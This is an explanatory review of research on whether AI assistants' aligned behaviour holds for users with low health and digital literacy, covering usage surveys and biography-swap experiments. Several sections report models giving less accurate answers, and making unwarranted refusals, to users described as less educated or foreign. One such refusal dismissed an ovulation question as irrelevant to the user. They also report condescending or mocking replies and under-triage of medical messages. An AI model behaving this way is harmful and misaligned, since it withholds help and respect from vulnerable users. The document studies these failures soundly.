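# Whether aligned AI behaviour holds for users with low digital and health literacy

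## What aligned behaviour means, and who has low digital or health literacy

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), which companies first train to predict text. The companies then train the assistants to be helpful and honest and to avoid harming the user or others, which is called aligned behaviour. They test for this behaviour mostly with written questions, and with raters and study volunteers who read well and are used to computers. But people who find written text, health information or digital services hard to use now use assistants too, often for health advice or because a public service has put one on its website. An assistant that behaves well with confident readers may not behave as well with these users.

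Suppose two women each have a sore, swollen left calf two days after a long flight. Ruth writes that her calf is swollen and warm, that she has just been on a nine-hour flight and that she takes the combined contraceptive pill. She asks whether this could be a blood clot and how soon she should see a doctor. Carol types "leg realy hurts since yestrday what can i take". Ruth has given most of what a doctor would ask for. Carol has left out the swelling, the flight and the pill because she had no way of knowing they mattered. A reasonable reply to what she typed is a paragraph on painkillers and rest, with a line near the end giving "unilateral oedema" (swelling on one side) as a reason to seek urgent care. That would be under-triage, meaning advice less urgent than the case needs. Ruth can check her reply against what she already suspects, but Carol has no suspicion of a clot to help her judge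 hers.

### Two kinds of literacy and how researchers measure them

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand, judge and act on health information. Digital literacy is the ability to use devices and online services, and to judge what they return. A person can have one without the other. Someone who does most everyday tasks on a phone may not know that a warm, swollen calf is a warning sign, while a retired nurse who recognises the sign may be unable to log in to an online service.

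Researchers measure health literacy either by testing people or by asking them about their own experience. The Newest Vital Sign, a screening test that American researchers introduced in 2005, shows people the nutrition label from a tub of ice cream and has six questions with right or wrong answers, such as how many calories the whole tub contains. Byrne, Pope and colleagues (2026), in *Health literacy and trust in health information sources in Ireland*, instead gave 448 adults the Health Literacy Questionnaire, which has nine scales. On some scales, people rate how far they agree with statements, such as those about feeling understood by their doctors. On others, they rate how hard they find a task, such as getting around the health system. The questionnaire has no pass mark, and its scores do not sort people into "low" or "high" health literacy.

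Researchers can also measure digital skills by observation or self-report. A tester can watch someone book an appointment online, but surveys that ask people what they can do, or how confident they feel, cost far less, and most of the large figures come from surveys.

A test and a self-rating can give different results for good reasons. The label test requires arithmetic, so a fluent reader who is bad with numbers can fail it. The questionnaire covers social support and dealings with doctors, so a poor reader with a patient GP and a helpful daughter may score well. People also rate difficulty by their own experience. Someone who has never had to weigh two conflicting sources may sincerely find health information easy to judge. Someone with several illnesses has dealt with much more of the difficult paperwork, which may partly explain why respondents with two or more chronic conditions scored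 lower on most of the scales in the Irish survey. The choice of measure matters for a study of AI assistants because the users of most concern include people who do not know what they are missing, and a self-rating is a poor way to find them.

### How many people

The most reliable count of adults who struggle with text comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, a test that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs about once a decade. Thirty-one countries and economies took part in the 2023 round. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 31% of adults had low skills, meaning they scored at or below Level 1, the second-lowest of six levels, in either literacy or numeracy. The share was 13% in Japan, 24% in England, 37% in the United States and 61% in Chile. Adults at this level typically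 struggle to find a single stated fact in a short text, follow simple instructions, fill in a basic form, or calculate with whole numbers and common measures. Carol would need most of these skills at once to follow a reply telling her to take two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day with food.

Because that definition counts adults who are weak in either literacy or numeracy, it covers more people than poor readers alone. *Unequal Skills Unequal Lives* (Meierkord, 2025) reported from the same survey that about one adult in four has low literacy. Among adults with low skills, OECD analysts found that 64% were weak in both domains, 20% in literacy only and 16% in numeracy only. So roughly one adult in twenty can read an answer about dosage reasonably well but may still get the sum wrong. The OECD also found that 18% of adults fall below basic proficiency in all three of the survey's domains,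 the third being adaptive problem solving, or reaching a goal when no ready-made method is available.

National surveys of health literacy give figures of a similar size, though they rely on self-ratings. Byrne and colleagues cite a 2011 European survey that classed 40% of Irish respondents as having inadequate or problematic health literacy, even though Ireland came second among the countries surveyed. A successor in 2019–21 put the limited group at 28%, but the methods had changed, so the drop may not be real. The Irish results of the next round are not out yet. Questions about actual mishaps may be more informative than self-ratings. In a 2024 survey of 1,000 Irish adults, which Byrne and colleagues also report, 17% understood little of what their GP, nurse or pharmacist told them, and 38% had taken the wrong dose of a medicine at least once. Embarrassment was the main reason people didn't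 ask again. A chat assistant removes that embarrassment, which is one reason to hope that it helps this group.

The most recent British figures on digital skills are also the loosest measure of them. *Three-quarters of adults facing digital barriers are of working age*, released in October 2026 by the digital inclusion charity Good Things Foundation, reports that 62% of UK adults face at least one challenge in using digital technology. Only half feel confident doing most of what they need to do online, and 40% worry about being left behind as services move online, up from 34% a year earlier.

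The 62% covers far more than low digital literacy. It matches the 34 million adults whom Good Things Foundation's *Only 1 in 3 UK adults are 'comfortably online'* (July 2026) counts as online "with some barriers or vulnerabilities". Those barriers include too little mobile data and low confidence in AI, as well as a lack of basic skills. In the same release, 72% of adults lack confidence using AI in daily life, so a software engineer with doubts about chatbots could plausibly be included. The narrower figure, 8 million adults without basic digital skills, is less than a quarter of the size and much closer to what digital literacy means. A still smaller group, about 2.2 million, appears as "offline" in July and, in October, as people who depend on others to go online for them. If they reach an assistant at all, they probably do so through a relative who types the question and reads out the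 answer.

### Age, poverty, disability and language

Low literacy overlaps with old age, poverty, disability and speaking a second language, but the same surveys contain reasons not to use one as a stand-in for another, as researchers are often tempted to do.

Age is the clearest case. Older adults generally do worse on the OECD's tests, yet in the Irish survey they rated themselves better than younger respondents did at dealing with health professionals and finding their way around the health system. The sample may explain part of this, because Byrne and colleagues recruited from an online panel of paid volunteers and ended up with nobody aged 80 or over and nobody who had left school before secondary level. But part of the difference is likely to be real, since decades of appointments teach people things that a reading test does not measure. On a broad measure, digital barriers are roughly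 as common among British adults under 65 as among older ones, since people under 65 make up three quarters of the adults who face these barriers and about three quarters of all adults.

Byrne and colleagues cite earlier European research that found low health literacy was more common among people with financial deprivation or low education. Still, only "almost half" of the British adults with digital barriers live on less than £30,000 a year. Disability does not necessarily lower literacy. A blind man with a screen reader, for example, may read better than most sighted people but still be unable to use a badly built chat window.

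The OECD has unusually good data on language because in 2023 it added a short "doorstep" interview, in 43 languages, for people who could not take the full survey. Of those who gave only this interview, 91% came from abroad, and half of these migrants had lived in the country for five years or less. Yet 31% of those who gave only the interview held a post-secondary qualification or higher. OECD analysts take this to mean that the obstacle in many countries was language and had little to do with schooling. These respondents account for only 1.6 percentage points of the 31% of adults with low skills, so the great majority of low-skilled adults could take the survey in a language it offered. A researcher who tests a model with clumsy English, or who recruits pensioners, is therefore studying something related to low literacy but not low literacy itself.

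### How developers shape an assistant, and what they ask of it

A language model fresh from predicting text will continue Carol's message in any number of ways, few of them useful to her. The usual next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people two or more answers to the same message and ask which is better. From many such choices they train a second model to predict how highly a person would rate any given answer. Then they adjust the assistant, over many rounds, so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. "Good" in this scheme means good in the eyes of the raters, and comparing two long answers is itself a demanding reading task that an adult at Level 1 could hardly do. (A rater who cannot check a fact may also prefer the answer that agrees with them.)

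Training no longer relies only on human ratings. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also has the model criticise and revise its own responses against written principles during training (Fortune, 2026). The principles therefore have some effect on how the model behaves. Both Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publish their principles.

Anthropic's principles start from respect for the user's competence. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". They want it to avoid excessive warnings, needless caution on medical questions, and condescension about a user's ability to handle information. They also rule out sycophancy, which Anthropic elsewhere explains as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. They worry that a model taught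 to always recommend professional help on emotional topics might come to care more about covering itself than about the person.

Their guidance on vulnerable users depends largely on context, much of which comes from the operator (the company or public body that builds a service on Claude). If the operator's instructions warn that users may be emotionally vulnerable, Claude should be more careful with risky information such as overdose thresholds. If the instructions describe a general assistant, Claude should lean towards answering, perhaps with a safety message in case the user is vulnerable. If there are no instructions, Claude may assume it is probably talking to a developer. Researchers often query models without instructions, so their results may describe behaviour meant for developers. Other passages apply more directly to Carol. Claude should look for the need behind a request, ask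 when a message is truly ambiguous, and always point to emergency services when life is at risk, whatever the operator wants.

OpenAI rewrote its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases its guidance on five values, of which two matter most here. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises "human agency" as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and says "care" includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that limits this: a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs and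 risks paternalism. It should bring up overlooked consequences and leave the decision with the user. An earlier update, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) for August, added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits and clarified how to handle false premises. Worried people who half-remember a health fact will often supply such premises.

Both companies ask their models to adapt to the person without presuming too much about them. A misspelt nine-word message makes it easy to presume too much. A model would be adapting if it used shorter words and asked about swelling, but it would be condescending, which Anthropic lists as a fault, if it left out the possibility of a clot on the assumption that it would only frighten her. The model has to judge the difference using very little text.

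### Four ways the behaviour can fail to hold

If Ruth's full question includes a sign that the writer left school at fifteen, the model may answer less accurately or more evasively than it would without that sign, or refuse to answer. Researchers call this targeted underperformance. The substance of the answer has to be worse. A change of wording alone does not count, since plainer language may be what the reader needs. This is the easiest failure to test for, because an experimenter can hold the question fixed and needs no human subjects.

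A user may be unable to give the assistant the information it needs. Carol can then fare worse even if the assistant treats everyone identically, because she didn't mention the flight or the pill. A good follow-up question could draw out these facts. Test questions that already include all the relevant facts will miss this problem.

A response can also contain the right advice in a form the user cannot understand. "Unilateral oedema" is an extreme example, but an adult who has trouble finding one stated fact in a short text may also miss a plain warning in the sixth paragraph.

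Lastly, users may be unable to tell a bad answer from a good one. The familiar error is over-trust, which means relying on an answer more than its accuracy warrants, but users may also reject correct advice because it sounds no better than a neighbour's. Honest signals of uncertainty help only users who notice them and know what to do next.

If aligned means only that what the assistant writes is accurate, honest and harmless, then only the first of these is a failure of alignment, and the rest are failures of schooling or of health services. The developers' own wording makes that narrow reading harder to defend. If the aim is to strengthen people's ability to understand and choose, a true answer that leaves Carol at home with a clot has not met it. The remedies also conflict. Short, plain, confident sentences are easier to follow but give the reader fewer reasons for doubt, and every follow-up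 question that might reveal the flight Carol didn't mention gives her more to read and type.

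## Surveys and interviews on who uses AI for health advice and how far they trust it

Surveys in Australia and the United States found heavier chatbot use among people with low health literacy, but a large American survey from 2026 found lighter use among people with less schooling. It is harder to tell how far users with low literacy trust the answers, because few surveys measure both literacy and trust.

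### The early picture from Australia

Ayre, Cvejic and McCaffery (2025), in *Use of ChatGPT to obtain health information in Australia, 2024*, surveyed 2,034 adults from a nationally representative panel in June 2024, online or by telephone. In the previous six months, 9.9% had asked ChatGPT a health question, which corresponds to about 1.9 million Australians. The researchers measured health literacy by asking people how confident they were filling out medical forms by themselves, and classed anyone who answered "somewhat" or lower as having limited or marginal health literacy.

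People with limited or marginal health literacy made up 10.9% of the sample but 18.4% of those who had asked ChatGPT about health. Those shares imply that about 17% of that group had done so, compared with about 9% of everyone else.

But Ayre and colleagues tested one characteristic at a time, and the users differed from other Australians in more than literacy. Nearly three quarters were under 45, and 38% spoke a language other than English at home, compared with 24% of the whole sample. An accountant who trained in Hanoi may well lack confidence with an Australian hospital form, so part of the link with literacy could be due to language. Education made no clear difference. The survey found only 187 users, of whom probably a few dozen had limited or marginal literacy.

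Of those 187 users, 61% had asked at least one question that would normally need a clinician, such as what their symptoms meant, what to do about them or whether to see a doctor. Carol's question about her leg is of this kind. Among people who knew of ChatGPT but had not used it for health, 39% said they would consider doing so in the next six months. In this group, people whose education ended at secondary school were more likely than postgraduates to consider asking a higher-risk question, and people over 65 were more likely to do so than people under 25. Riskier questions may therefore become more common as use spreads to older and less-educated people.

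In March 2026 Ayre told InSight+ (2026), the news magazine of the Medical Journal of Australia, that use had probably grown a great deal since then. One reason was that Google now shows AI-written overviews in its search results. Someone who types symptoms into a search box can read AI health advice without ever choosing an assistant, and would truthfully answer no to a survey question about ChatGPT. (Ayre's group, the Sydney Health Literacy Lab, has also tested a short animation that made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT the riskier questions.)

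### How low literacy and a degree can both go with more use

*Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* (Reading Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 574 Americans aged 50 and over through Prolific, an online panel. Of these, 63% had used ChatGPT for medical information at least once. The odds of use were higher among people with inadequate health literacy (adjusted odds ratio 2.36) and among people with a graduate degree (adjusted odds ratio 2.57, compared with high school or less). These two results seem contradictory, since people with more education usually have higher health literacy.

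Among respondents with high school education or less, 86 of 171 (50%) had used ChatGPT for medical information, compared with 139 of 183 (76%) among those with a graduate degree. Those with a graduate degree were therefore about one and a half times as likely to have used it. The odds ratio is larger, at 3.1, because it compares the number who had used ChatGPT divided by the number who had not, which was about 3.2 for those with a graduate degree and about 1 for those with high school education or less.

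The adjusted ratio of 2.57 comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimates how graduates differ from non-graduates who are alike in age, sex, race, finances, insurance and health literacy. Graduates used ChatGPT more than non-graduates with the same health literacy. The literacy ratio is also adjusted for education, so people with inadequate health literacy used ChatGPT more than others with the same level of education.

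If half of people with a high school education and adequate health literacy have used ChatGPT for medical information, the model would predict use by about 70% of otherwise similar people with inadequate health literacy, and by about 72% of otherwise similar people with a graduate degree. Odds ratios multiply in a model of this kind, so for people with both, such as a retired engineer who can't follow a discharge letter, the predicted odds are about six to one, or 86%.

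One plausible explanation is that education makes people comfortable with the software, while trouble understanding doctors gives them a reason to use it. Illness could also explain the literacy result, since people with several chronic conditions rated their health literacy lower in the Irish survey and have more to ask about. The American analysis did not adjust for illness, so low literacy itself may not have led people to ChatGPT.

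The literacy figure is also less certain than the education figure. Its confidence interval runs from 1.30 to 4.52, and the counts published by Reading Turchioe and colleagues give an unadjusted ratio of 2.6, not the 3.28 in their table. Both ratios point to more use among people with inadequate literacy, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

These respondents were hardly typical of older Americans. Seventy per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, and 93% went online more than once a day. Those with inadequate health literacy mostly had good digital access, so the study offers little evidence about people who lack both health and digital literacy.

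### What Americans use chatbots for

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of the general population, which covered 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 34% of adults, and 17% of those aged 65 and over, used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. In the Prolific sample, 23 of the 42 people aged 70 and over (55%) had used ChatGPT for medical information. That study was published five months before Pew's fieldwork. The two surveys asked different questions, but a gap that wide suggests that the online volunteers were unusually keen users.

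In Pew's survey, use rose with education and income. Chatbots were used for health by 44% of college graduates and nearly a quarter (23%) of adults with a high school education or less, and by 48% of upper-income adults and 28% of lower-income adults. The rise with education matches the education result from Prolific. It does not contradict the literacy result, because Kikuchi and colleagues broke their figures down by education and income, not by health literacy.

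Speed was the most common reason, given by 28% of all adults, followed by working out the cause of symptoms (25%). Between 20% and 22% wanted information at little or no cost, information about treatments, more detail on a doctor's diagnosis, or help with lab results. Eighteen percent of adults, just over half of chatbot health users, asked about things they were uncomfortable discussing. Some people evidently ask chatbots questions that they, like the embarrassed Irish patients, would not ask a clinician. Pew did not report whether discomfort was a more common reason among people with less schooling.

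KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, found in a March poll that cost and access to care also drove many people to AI for health information, particularly younger users. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. More than half of the users turned to AI before or after seeing a doctor. But among those who had used it for health in the past 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they could not. A wrong answer is more dangerous for those who could not pay, because someone with medical training may never check it.

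Estimates of how many Americans use AI for health vary widely. Gallup found that a quarter did and Pew a third, while *Trends in perception of generative AI in healthcare by US adult demographics* cites a 2025 figure of three in five. Differences of about ten points between such surveys may therefore reflect wording or sampling more than a change in behaviour.

### Helpful, accurate and trusted

In Pew's June survey, 47% of people who used chatbots for health information called it extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too or not at all helpful. Pew reported these ratings for all users together, so it is unclear whether people with less education were more or less satisfied.

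A high helpfulness rating is also weak evidence that the advice was right. Carol might call a clear paragraph on painkillers very helpful, and if the clot dissolved by itself, she would never learn that the advice had been poor. In an earlier Pew survey reported by Healthcare Dive, only 18% rated chatbots extremely or very accurate, though nearly half found them very convenient and more than 40% said the information was easy to understand. Many people therefore seem to use chatbots for health without believing the answers are highly accurate.

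Opinions also depend on who is using the AI. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 60% of the same June sample were uncomfortable with AI being used for healthcare tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. Yet a quarter of that sample used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms. People may be more willing to accept AI they choose to use themselves than AI their clinic chooses for them. Survey questions about "trust in AI" that don't specify which AI, or who is using it, will mix these attitudes together.

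### Whether trust rises or falls with literacy

Sönmez (2026), in *Health literacy and attitudes toward clinical AI*, measured both health literacy and trust in 354 adults recruited in public squares, community centres and educational venues in three districts of Istanbul. Participants rated their own health literacy on a 14-item scale and their agreement with statements about clinical AI, three of which concerned trust in the information it produces.

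With age, gender and education held equal, people who rated their literacy one standard deviation higher reported trust that was, on average, 0.385 standard deviations higher. Literacy was more strongly linked to the perceived benefits of AI (0.503) and the intention to use it (0.418). The whole model accounted for only 17% of the variation in trust.

Sönmez suggests that health-literate people interpret AI advice more effectively and check it against what they already know. The study did not test this, since participants never had to judge an AI answer. A simpler explanation is that people who feel confident about health information also feel confident about new sources of it. The influence could also run the other way, if chatbot explanations make people rate their own understanding more highly. Sönmez acknowledges that the survey cannot establish causes, and names income, numeracy and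 earlier experience with technology as possible confounders.

Results from elsewhere only partly agree:

| Survey | Who took part | What went together |
|---|---|---|
| Ayre and colleagues | 2,034 Australian adults | Lower health literacy and more use |
| Reading Turchioe and colleagues | 574 US adults aged 50 and over | Lower health literacy and more use; more education and more use |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 3,488 US adults | More education or income and more use |
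| Sönmez | 354 adults in Istanbul | Higher health literacy, more trust and more intention to use |

Heavier use in Australia is compatible with lower trust among the same people, since someone who can't get an appointment may ask a chatbot they only partly trust. The results on use and intention are harder to reconcile. In Istanbul, people with higher literacy were keener to use AI, while in Australia and the United States those with lower literacy used it more. Reading Turchioe and colleagues also cite their own earlier finding that adults with lower health literacy were more open to AI-based tools in their care.

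Much of the difference probably comes from who took part and what the researchers asked. In Istanbul, 42.5% of participants were aged 18 to 24 and only 25 people had stopped at high school, so those with "lower literacy" were often students who felt unsure about health information. Sönmez also asked about clinical AI in general, whereas the Australian and American researchers asked whether people had used ChatGPT.

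Two other surveys offer indirect evidence. *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence* covered 403 adults in Saudi Arabia who had used generative AI for health in the past year. Those with higher incomes were more likely to be frequent users, consistent with Pew's income figures. Because the sample included only users, it can't show who doesn't use AI for health. In the United States, NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care. This runs against the Istanbul pattern if people with poor access also tend to have low literacy, but many uninsured people read well.

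None of these surveys is good at reaching the people with the least literacy. The survey by Reading Turchioe and colleagues required participants to read English, and Sönmez's required Turkish. The Australian researchers did better by offering a telephone interview. Even so, someone who relies on a relative to type may not count as a user. The Australian questionnaire let people report asking about the symptoms of "someone I know", but it recorded the literacy of the person who typed.

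### From stated trust to what people do

Australian users gave ChatGPT an average of 3.1 out of 5 for trust. The survey did not record how accurate the answers were or what people did with them, so it cannot show whether that is too much trust. Someone who rates a chatbot two out of five might still follow its advice on a Sunday night because they have nobody else to ask, and someone who rates it four might ring the clinic anyway. For this reason, some researchers run experiments instead.

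Shaddy Hanna, a GP in western Sydney who also does research on AI, told InSight+ that patients increasingly consult ChatGPT before an appointment, sometimes late at night when they cannot reach a GP. Many arrive better informed and with more specific questions, but Hanna worries that the answers can be so coherent and confident that patients trust them almost as a replacement for a consultation. If so, some patients are judging answers by how well they read, which is a poor guide for anyone who can't check the content. This is one doctor's impression of patients who made an appointment, so it leaves out people who treated themselves at home instead.

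## Experiments that change only what the model knows about the user

Researchers can test whether an assistant treats people with low literacy differently by writing the messages themselves. They send a model the same question several times, change only what the message reveals about the writer, and compare the answers. Surveys cannot show whether the treatment differs, because people with low literacy also ask different questions.

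Most of these experiments put a short biography before the question. Researchers could send the model Ruth's question about her calf once with a pharmacist's biography, once with the biography of someone who left school at fifteen, and once with no biography, as a control. But any paragraph of irrelevant detail may make a model's answers worse, so if the answer with a biography is worse than the control, that does not prove that schooling was the cause. To show that, researchers need to compare two biographies that differ only in schooling.

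### An early finding and a failed repeat

The idea goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022), which placed descriptions of "very educated" and "very uneducated" users before questions from TruthfulQA, a test built on popular misconceptions. The models gave less accurate answers to the users described as uneducated. Perez and colleagues called this sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability. However, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) point out in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* that the earlier study did not test publicly available models and reported no control. The gap could therefore have come partly from better answers to educated users.

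Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, could not reproduce this result. In June 2024 they gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, 750 reasoning tasks that they had checked by hand for errors. Accuracy fell by about 1% with either kind of user biography, and neither drop was statistically significant.

This is evidence against models generally giving uneducated people worse answers, but a narrower effect is still possible. Vaugrante and colleagues used arithmetic, common-sense and science tasks. TruthfulQA includes a popular wrong answer to every question, so a model that favours the answers it expects an uneducated person to believe has more chances to make mistakes there. A drop of four percentage points in a single model could also easily go undetected in 750 tasks.

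### Jimmy, Alexei and the two doctors

Poole-Dayan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a much fuller test, published at the AAAI conference on AI in 2026. They used GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of the time, and the far smaller Llama 3 8B. Each model answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

The less educated users included Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'" and likes fishing and fixing old cars, and Alexei, from a Russian village, who has similar hobbies and writes broken English. Their educated counterparts were Dr Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston, and Dr Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is imperfect. The model received a biography and a multiple-choice question, and was told to pick one option. The researchers marked each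 response as correct, incorrect or, if the model chose nothing, refused.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they were given no biography. On SciQ, Claude's drop for less educated users was clearly significant. Llama's was significant only for the less educated non-native speaker, and only at a looser threshold than usual (p < 0.1). GPT-4's slight drops were not significant. Overall, accuracy fell most for the less educated non-native speaker.

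Jimmy and Dr Williams differ in much more than schooling, so the researchers also wrote matched pairs with the same hobbies and very similar language. One pair was American and the other Iranian. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
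| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude shows targeted underperformance most clearly. It did almost as well when the user's biography described an educated Iranian as when there was no biography, but when the Iranian had little schooling, it answered about 260 more of the 1,000 science questions wrongly or not at all. For the less educated American, its score fell by only about four points on each test.

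Llama's results show why a control is not enough. Its SciQ score fell by 12 to 23 points with every biography, and it gave the educated American worse answers than the less educated one. Distraction explains this better than a response to the user's education does. On TruthfulQA, most of the biographies improved its score.

GPT-4 showed no significant difference in this comparison. But when the researchers wrote another set of biographies for less educated users from the United States, Iran and China, its SciQ score fell from 96.2% to between 93.1% and 94.1%, a small but significant drop. The size of the effect depends on the wording of the biography, so no single figure from this study represents the penalty for low education.

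### Refusals, and answers the model could have given

Claude refused 3.61% of questions when given no user biography and 10.9% when the biography described a foreign user with little education. GPT-4 and Llama refused no more often for these users than they did with no biography.

Claude's refusal rate rose only for users who were both foreign and less educated. It was 3.01% for less educated Americans, slightly below the control, and 3.77% for educated foreigners. Claude's lower accuracy for less educated Americans therefore came from more wrong answers, a harm that a service monitoring only refusals would miss.

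When a less educated user asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that the question was unrelated to his interests, such as fishing and folk music, and that he should ask a doctor. Claude answered the same question correctly for all the other users and in the control condition, which had no biography. The refusal therefore can't be justified by a lack of knowledge, since only the biography had changed. Other topics on which Claude withheld answers from less educated users from Iran or Russia included nuclear power, drugs, female health and the 9/11 attacks.

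In another reply, Claude said a question's terms were too technical for someone with the user's experience of village life, and that it did not want to mislead him by guessing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that feedback training may discourage models from answering people they might misinform. Such a reply is unhelpful whatever its cause, and it is also untrue if the model could have answered without guessing.

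*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a much wider range of users. It examined 2,000 cases in which adding a biography of the user changed whether a model's answer was correct. In 868 cases, the model claimed not to know something. In 206, it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the person asking. One model declined to tell a professional swimmer from Colombia who invented the hovercraft, saying that the question had nothing to do with swimming. Models can evidently withhold facts because they treat the biography as a limit on what the user could want to know, even without any prejudice about education.

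### How common the condescension was

The most widely quoted figure from the MIT study is that Claude used condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of its refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues looked for such language in refusals, and MIT News' *Study* also gives the figure as a share of refusals rather than of all answers. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from the group it refused most often, and 43.74% of that is just under 5% of all the group's questions.

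The exact denominator is a little unclear because some of the paper's examples contain an answer. In one, Claude told Alexei that the right answer was a bar graph and ended the reply in imitation broken English.

In several of the examples, Claude wrote as if it were the villager, with remarks about life in "my village". It may have taken the biography as a role to play, since many developers begin a prompt by assigning one. Akpinar and colleagues saw models adopt the user's identity in 35 of their 2,000 cases. Some of the mockery would then come from a misunderstanding of the prompt, but a user who asked about inflation and got a caricature of himself would find it about as insulting.

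### How far the biographies resemble real users

Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot as Jimmy does. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that a language model wrote most of their biographies, and that the results may be exaggerated because models tend to caricature the people they describe. The matched pairs partly address this objection, since Claude did worse for the less educated member of each pair even though the descriptions were otherwise almost the same. But they cannot show that ordinary users would tell the model enough about themselves to cause the effect.

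An assistant could get that information from a stored profile. Some assistants keep facts from earlier conversations, so a user who once asked for help with a job application may already have revealed when they left school. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of 13 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Adding an irrelevant user profile lowered accuracy on standard tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge by up to 4.3%. Accuracy changed less in OpenAI's models than in Google's Gemini models. The profiles did not single out people with little education, so the result shows only that background information can interfere with answers to unrelated questions.

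The multiple-choice format is another reason for caution, because health advice is rarely a choice between four options. In an open answer, a model might give Alexei the right fact in plainer words or bury it under warnings, and the MIT test could not detect either. A model's behaviour could also depend on whether a user states an identity or only reveals it through their writing. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two small models refused more often when users stated their race or nationality, but hardly ever when the request was in dialect.

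Developers have also replaced all three of the models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested. Akpinar and colleagues directly compared an older model with its successor by placing one-line descriptions of users at three reading levels before factual questions. On yes-or-no questions from biomedical research, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 40.8% for advanced readers and 31.0% for the lowest level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52.2% and 51.1%, so the gap had almost disappeared. On a set of very difficult science questions, the newer model still scored 53.8% for advanced readers and 48.5% for the lowest level.

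Tone also improved. Claude 3 Sonnet often lectured users described as credulous and made assumptions about their ability to think critically, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this much less. The descriptions again limit how far the results apply to adults with low literacy, because one example of the lowest reading level is "a young student" and the models may have been responding to a child.

These scores also come from models instructed to act as an objective question-answering assistant. On a test of short factual questions, an unrelated biography changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 22% without the instruction and by 0.3% with it. The instruction helped the older model much less, reducing the change from 89% to 58%. An operator could easily add such an instruction.

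### When the writing is the only clue

Carol has not told the assistant about her education, but her spelling and lack of capital letters may suggest her level of schooling. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features affect medical advice. They took 61 cancer-patient messages written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered each message in nine ways that should not matter to a doctor, including typos, extra spaces, and more uncertain or more colourful language. Then they sent every version to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med.

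For each reply, the researchers recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get something further, such as a test. A model's advice can change even when the message stays the same, so they also sent the original messages again and subtracted that variation. A 7 in the table below means that about seven more messages in every 100 got different advice than chance would explain. For the last column, they used clinicians' answers to identify patients who needed more than home care.

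| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Wrongly advised to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

The last column shows under-triage. Typos, the most obvious sign of a poor writer, added fewer of these errors than any other change in the table, while removing capital letters added more than twice as many as typos did. So someone typing hurriedly on a phone could be affected as much as someone who left school early.

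The figures for colourful and uncertain language are less reliable than the rest. Llama 3 8B rewrote those messages, while a simple program made the other three changes. The colourful versions were 17 or 18 words longer on average, so the rewriting may have altered the emphasis. The same small model also classified the advice in every reply, although the researchers checked the classifications by hand.

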